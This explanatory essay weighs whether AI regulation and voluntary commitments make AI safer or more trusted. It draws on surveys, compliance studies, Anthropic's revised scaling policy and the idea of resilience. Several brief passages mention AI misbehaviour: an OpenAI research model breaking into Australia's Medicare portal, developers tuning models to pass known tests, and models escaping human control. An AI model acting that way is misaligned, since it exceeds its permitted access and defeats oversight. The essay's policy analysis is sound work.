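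The government could start with its own purchases. A public hospital, for instance, could refuse to buy an assistant unless an auditor had examined the underlying model's developer with at least limited assurance. Such a rule wouldn't affect developers that sell nothing to governments, and some frontier developers sell hardly anything. The hospital would also still need to do its own checks of the assistant.

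## Does regulation make AI more trustworthy?

Regulation could make AI systems safer and make people trust them more, but either can happen without the other. Patients may trust the hospital's assistant more if it gets a CE mark, even though nobody has improved it. If a new rule makes pharmacists read every scanned letter, patients will be safer, but most of them will never hear about the rule.

### What people say about AI laws

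The University of Melbourne ran the largest survey on the subject and shared the cost with the consulting firm KPMG. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. They collected the answers between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). At that time, California had not yet passed SB 53, and most of the EU AI Act did not yet apply.

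Of those surveyed, 70% said AI needs regulation and 17% said it doesn't. Only 43% thought the existing rules and safeguards were good enough. In Finland, 86% wanted regulation and 23% were satisfied with the current rules, while in India 48% wanted it and 73% were satisfied. Laws or policies on responsible use would make 84% of respondents more willing to trust an AI system. Approval by an independent third party would do so for 74%, the lowest figure among the eight measures surveyed.

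In the survey, people who thought the rules were adequate also tended to trust AI. The correlation was 0.67, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The survey can't show that better laws would increase trust.

Part of the correlation comes from the wording of the questions. Gillespie and colleagues measured satisfaction with the rules by asking people whether they agreed with four statements, one of which was that there are "enough safeguards to make me feel comfortable" with AI. Anyone who trusts AI is likely to agree with that.

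Most people were also judging rules they knew little about, as some 83% were not aware of any law or policy on AI in their own country. Among people with high incomes, 69% thought the rules were sufficient, compared with 28% of those with low incomes, although rich and poor people in the same country live under the same laws. Many answers probably reflect general optimism about technology or government, which would raise both trust in AI and satisfaction with the law.

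The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, between two rounds of the survey. The share of Germans who found AI regulation adequate fell from 41% in 2022 to 31% in 2024. This gives no support to the idea that passing a law creates trust by itself, but it's a weak test because few people had heard of the Act and little of it was in force.

Experiments can provide stronger evidence of cause and effect. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues asked 302 people about imaginary AI systems with and without a label saying that auditors had found the system trustworthy. The label increased people's stated trust and their willingness to use the system, especially when the stakes were high. But participants could not check whether a system deserved its label, so an undeserved label would presumably have increased their trust just as much.

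Stated attitudes are also a poor guide to behaviour. In the Melbourne survey, 54% of people were wary of trusting AI, yet 66% used it regularly. Neither study measured whether the AI was safe, so a law that led patients to trust a bad assistant could appear successful in a survey.

### What compliance studies have found

There is no good evidence yet on whether the AI Act or SB 53 has prevented any harm. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, and California's first official summaries are not due until 2027. According to the law firm ZwillGen, these will cover incidents, summarized by the emergency office, and whistleblower reports, summarized by the attorney general. Researchers have studied companies' written responses to the laws.

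*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) looked at Hugging Face about a month after the EU gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose models. It found 1,394 cards (pages describing what people have uploaded) that mentioned the Act. Of these, 1,128 mostly contained a short statement about who was responsible for complying, rather than how anyone had complied. Such a statement is little help to a hospital that wants to build on a model. The study covered only English text, and some developers may meet their duties without naming the Act.

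Frontier developers write much more in their safety frameworks, but they keep changing them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across versions. Zhu counted changes that affected what a commitment covers, who has to act, how firmly it binds them, or something similarly important. About 75% of these changes weakened or removed a commitment.

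Zhu then checked whether developers had disclosed each change in their own announcements or lists of changes. For 64% of the changes, these did not make clear exactly what had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if vague hints count as disclosure. By the stricter standard, developers failed to disclose 70% of the changes that weakened or removed commitments, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them.

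These figures warrant some caution because a Claude model did the first round of coding, Zhu reviewed about a third of its decisions, and no second person coded the documents independently. He also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one way and weaker in another. The collection starts before either law applied, so it doesn't measure what the laws achieved.

SB 53 requires a developer that significantly changes its safety framework to publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days, but the developer doesn't have to list the commitments it altered. Zhu wants the law to require such a list. This would take companies almost no extra work, and Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of some revisions.

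Even a complete list would not show whether a company keeps its commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the effectiveness of these frameworks is uncertain and that outside checks on whether developers follow them remain limited.

Driverless cars are a more encouraging example. US regulators require companies to report crashes, and without those reports nobody could have compared Waymo's record with that of human drivers. The rule has made the cars' safety much easier to judge, whether or not it has reduced crashes. But Cruise's false report shows that such a rule works only if somebody checks what companies send.

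### Inspections that reduced injuries

The best evidence that enforcing safety rules can prevent harm comes from ordinary workplaces. The effect of inspections is usually hard to measure because inspectors tend to visit places that have just had accidents. But California's workplace-safety agency randomly chose some employers in dangerous industries to inspect. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that could have been chosen but weren't.

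The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries, and the cost of their injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put companies out of business.

Both groups had to follow the same rules, so the difference came from the inspections. The result is therefore more encouraging for laws with inspectors than for SB 53, which has none.

The result should apply fairly well to the hospital's assistant. A health authority could choose hospitals at random, plant dangerous prescription requests to see who catches them, and compare medication errors over the following years. These errors are common enough to count, and pharmacists can recognize dangerous ones.

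It applies poorly to catastrophes caused by frontier models. An inspector can see that a saw has no guard, but nobody can reliably tell whether a model would try to escape human control. Catastrophes are also so rare that a successful law and a useless one could have the same record for years. In BCS's *AI Regulation*, an account of a discussion among British engineers, the systems engineer Chris Elliott says aviation became the safest way to travel because people investigated every crash and learned from it. That approach only works if society can recover from the accidents.

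### Costs, outdated rules and lobbying

Critics of regulation often start with its cost. A technical file and an outside assessment cost a ten-person vendor a much larger share of its income than they cost Google. Strict rules may also keep useful products away from people. Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues (2026) note in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* that companies have sometimes released new models late in those markets, or not at all.

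A delay can even lead to deaths if the new product is safer than the old one. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have had about 840 more injury crashes than its driverless taxis over the same 271 million miles, so a law that kept those taxis off the road would have done harm.

In *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI* (2020), Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argued that because engineers have to meet strict requirements before building a bridge or a power plant, it makes little sense to ask less of the driverless car that crosses the bridge or the AI that runs the plant. They also expected common rules to help European companies by letting them compete on more equal terms.

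The cost objection is stronger against the EU's product rules, which can apply to a small vendor, than against SB 53, whose heaviest duties apply only to large companies. The argument about delay depends on knowing that a product is safe. Cruise also ran driverless taxis, and in 2022 nobody could have been sure which company would turn out better.

A second worry is that laws lock in today's methods, and Anthropic's experience supports this. In *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*, Anthropic (2026) says the capability thresholds it set in 2023 proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. By 2026, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but such trials take so long that more powerful models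 are available before they finish.

Anthropic could rewrite its policy, and it published three more versions between April and May 2026, while a legislature would have needed years. Lawmakers usually deal with this by putting the goal in the law and leaving the method to standards that experts can update, as in Britain's safety-case rules. This makes the law vague, as with the EU's "appropriate" accuracy, and companies can exploit a vague rule until the standards arrive. For frontier models, a vague rule is probably still better than a precise one based on a bad test, which would give people false confidence.

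The companies with the most at stake also help write the rules. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53, which lost provisions on safety and liability. Anthropic says that the principles behind policies like its own helped inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice. Leading companies can easily obey a law modelled on what they already do.

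AI companies lobby to shape the law, but without a law they would write all the rules themselves and could drop them whenever they liked. A good response to lobbying is to publish drafts, pay for independent experts and let outsiders check the results. Lobbying is a weak reason to leave the companies unregulated, especially as SB 53 at least spares their small competitors.

### When a certificate replaces safety

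In AlgoSoc's *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, describes how the Peanut Corporation of America sold peanuts contaminated with salmonella despite a certification system. When a test came back positive, the company's chief executive, Stewart Parnell, told staff to test again until they got a negative result. Nine people died, and a court later sentenced Parnell to 28 years in prison.

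Dobbe expects AI companies to treat tests of their models in the same way. A developer could do this without fraud by adjusting a model until it passes a known test. Even honest companies can come to treat compliance as an end in itself. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 automated tools that claim to tell companies whether they meet the Act. The tools varied so much in quality that the researchers recommend them only for early orientation and warn of a "false sense of compliance". The hospital's vendor might run such a tool and file the report without ever discovering the scanned letters.

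Ibrahim Habli, one of the York engineers who criticised frontier safety cases, said in the BCS discussion that a certificate doesn't always mean competence. He wanted practical guidance and a culture of safety more than further principles. These are good reasons to inspect how a system works in use, as California's workplace inspectors do, and not just check its documents. But they don't show that companies would do better without any certificate. The peanut company's customers probably wouldn't have been safer without any testing.

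More broadly, Dobbe argues that testing frontier models distracts governments from methods that already work. In his view, software becomes dangerous once it is too complex for anyone to say what it should and shouldn't do. General-purpose models are this complex by design, so he calls a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron. Harm arises when a model interacts with people, other machines and institutions in a particular setting, and system safety researchers have studied such settings for decades. Certifying the model would overlook these interactions and help companies keep the model secret.

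Dobbe is right that testing a model reveals little about the hospital that uses it, as the STPA analysis of the hospital's assistant showed. But he also claimed that the real risks have nothing to do with a model's capabilities, and events since 2023 have contradicted him. OpenAI's research model could get into Australia's Medicare portal only because it was good at breaking into computers. No customer had put it to use, so a hazard analysis of a hospital would never have covered it. Governments need people to examine both the model and its uses, and Dobbe's complaint is fair where they pay only for examining the model.

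Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford raise a more basic objection to the AI Act in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, arguing that the EU treats AI as trustworthy when its risks are acceptable. Officials and experts can judge a risk acceptable because the benefits outweigh it, but that doesn't settle whether people have good reason to trust the system or whether they will. The three scholars reviewed research on trust in public-sector AI and concluded that the EU is overselling what its law can do. People might end up trusting a system more or less than it deserves.

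One dangerous prescription in 100,000 might be an acceptable risk for a hospital. But patients would have little reason to rely on a hospital that stayed within that limit if it hid its mistakes or ignored their complaints.

A defender of the Act could answer that all bridges and medicines carry some accepted risk, so a trustworthy system need not be free of risk. The Act also requires logs, human oversight and reports of serious incidents, which give people some grounds for trust beyond a low failure rate. These are good reasons to support what the Act requires, but they don't show that obeying it makes a system trustworthy. The Melbourne survey also suggests that many people form their opinion of AI without knowing the law exists.

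### How well companies keep voluntary promises

Governments can also ask companies for voluntary commitments instead of imposing binding rules. In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight commitments, such as having outsiders attack their models and protecting model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024.

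The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 of them scored zero.

A zero means that a company published no evidence. There are good reasons to keep security arrangements private, and the companies had mostly not promised to publish anything. But without published evidence, outsiders couldn't tell whether the companies had kept their promises, and the White House had set up no way to check. Five of the six companies that signed the 2026 accord had also signed in 2023, though the new accord at least has deadlines.

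The best-known promise by a single company was Anthropic's safety policy, which the company had described as a commitment not to train or release models capable of causing catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would stop if it couldn't build the safeguards in time. Anthropic dropped that language on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund set out the main changes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

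| Subject | Before | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if Anthropic can't keep the risk acceptable | It implied that it would pause | It makes no such promise |
| Protecting weights from state attackers | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Required, whatever competitors do |
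| Overall assessment of risk | No regular public report | A public report every three to six months |
| Plans for future safety work | Broad standards, mostly undefined | Specific public goals that are not binding |

Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety policy was competition. It argued that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act, and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide. The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to decide that a model was not yet too capable, because it would otherwise have to pause.

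Critics answered that a promise abandoned because of competition was never worth much, since competition was always going to make it hard to keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding any public reports. They also note that Anthropic sets its own goals and largely judges its own progress.

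Anthropic's old promise to pause was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the pause was binding. They disliked the new policy at first but came to prefer it, because they would rather a company admit its limits than leave in place a commitment it wouldn't honor.

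They are probably right about that choice, and the August report that METR usefully criticised exists because of the new policy. But the episode is bad news for anyone relying on voluntary promises, since Anthropic withdrew this one before it had to make any sacrifice to keep it.

The promises in Anthropic's safety policy had some effect while they were easy enough to keep. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better filters against biological and chemical weapons, which it switched on in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version, and laws now require large developers to have such a policy.

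SB 53 would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause. The law lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes and justifies the change, and Anthropic keeps a separate document to meet its legal duties. A rule that applied to every developer would remove the reason Anthropic gave for backing out, at least among companies subject to the law. Williams and Freund reach the same conclusion and think Anthropic should lobby harder for strong regulation.

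### Preparing for the failures that get through

Laws and promises that constrain developers do little about a model that a criminal has stolen, or one from a country with different rules. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want many kinds of defence, not only well-behaved models. They say the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

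They present this as part of their worldview and don't measure the neglect. They are also starting a research organisation to work on it. Their worldview builds on *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. If institutions change slowly, as they expect, there should be time to strengthen them.

A hospital practises resilience when its staff rehearse running the clinic by telephone. A company that makes DNA does something similar when it refuses to produce any sequence that isn't on an approved list, because the refusal works against every attacker, whichever AI model helped them. These measures reduce how much depends on AI being trustworthy, but they don't make it more trustworthy.

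Resilience measures can't undo every harm. A hospital can't make a patient's records private again once an attacker has published them, and a society can't recover from extinction. Resilience also shifts the burden of handling AI failures from developers to everyone else, and a developer that expects hospitals to cope with its failures may take less care to prevent them.

It works best alongside binding rules, because the people who need to prepare often lack information that only developers have. Services Australia, for example, lacked such information after the Medicare breach.
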